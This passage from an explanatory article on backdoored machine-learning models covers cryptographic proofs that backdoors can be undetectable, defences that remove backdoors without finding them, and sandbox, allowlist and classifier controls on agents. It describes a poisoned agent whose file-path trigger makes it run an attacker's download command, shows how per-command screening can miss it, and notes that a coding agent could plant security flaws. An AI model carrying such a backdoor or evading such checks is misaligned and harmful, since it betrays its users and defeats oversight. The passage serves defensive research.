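They prove this in two settings. In one, the defender can send inputs to the model but cannot read its parameters. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can verify. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the attacker's answer. Finding such an input without the secret key would mean forging a signature, which the proof assumes is infeasible, as everyday internet security does. This backdoor works for any classifier, but someone who could read the model's code might notice the check.

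In the other setting, the defender can read everything, including the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof for this setting covers only certain simple models that begin with a layer of random features, not the deep networks in common use. The attacker trains honestly on clean data but draws the random features from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret direction. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

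Both results require a dishonest trainer. Someone who only adds pages to a training set cannot build a signature check into the model or choose its random numbers. The theorem rules out a detector that works against every possible trainer, but it is consistent with TrojAI's high scores on backdoors made in ordinary ways.

Removal may still be possible, because a defender can disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and other colleagues (2024) show how in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Suppose the right answer to an input $x$ is always $3x$, and a model $F$ follows this rule except at a secret trigger, $x = 7$, where it outputs 0 instead of 21. The defender never asks about $x$ directly, but picks a random number $r$ and computes

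$$F(x + r) - F(r)$$

With $r = 2$, this is 27 − 6, or 21, the correct answer for the trigger. The model receives only 9 and 2, which look random, so the attacker cannot arrange for them to activate the backdoor. If one choice of $r$ happens to make an input match the trigger, repeating the process with other choices and taking the most common result corrects the error. The method relies on knowing that the true rule is approximately linear or has some similarly simple structure, and nobody knows such a rule for recognising a stop sign or answering a question.

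Selective amnesia, developed by one of the TrojAI teams, is a more practical attempt at blind removal. The defender briefly trains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it forgets both its task and any backdoor, then restores the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. The method did well in tests on images and text, but it does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper shows that an attacker can build some backdoors to survive further training.

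### Limits on what an agent can do

If a poisoned model might pass every test, the remaining defence is to restrict what it can do. This matters most for agents, because the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted does no harm until a computer runs the attacker's command. Checking each command before it runs also avoids having to find the trigger. In their most successful attack, the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, and a company could not remove such paths without making the agent less useful.

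Hu and colleagues suggest several controls but did not test them. The agent can run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, with only the permissions its task requires. The agent can also be limited to a list of approved commands, a person can confirm risky operations, and a separate classifier can screen each command before it runs.

Controls that depend on judging each command will sometimes fail. Hu and colleagues' largest model wrote the malicious command in about half of its attempts when the file path was present. If a classifier stopped 99% of these commands, about 0.5% of attempts would still succeed, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be roughly 40%. A person asked to confirm the command might not do much better, since it looks like routine software setup. A sandbox that cannot connect to unknown addresses would block the malicious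 download every time, but it would also block legitimate downloads from those addresses.

None of these controls helps much if the harm is in the agent's work rather than its commands. A coding agent with a backdoor could write a program with a subtle security flaw without running anything suspicious. The sandbox would protect the computer the agent works on, but the finished program would still contain the flaw, so somebody would have to review the code.
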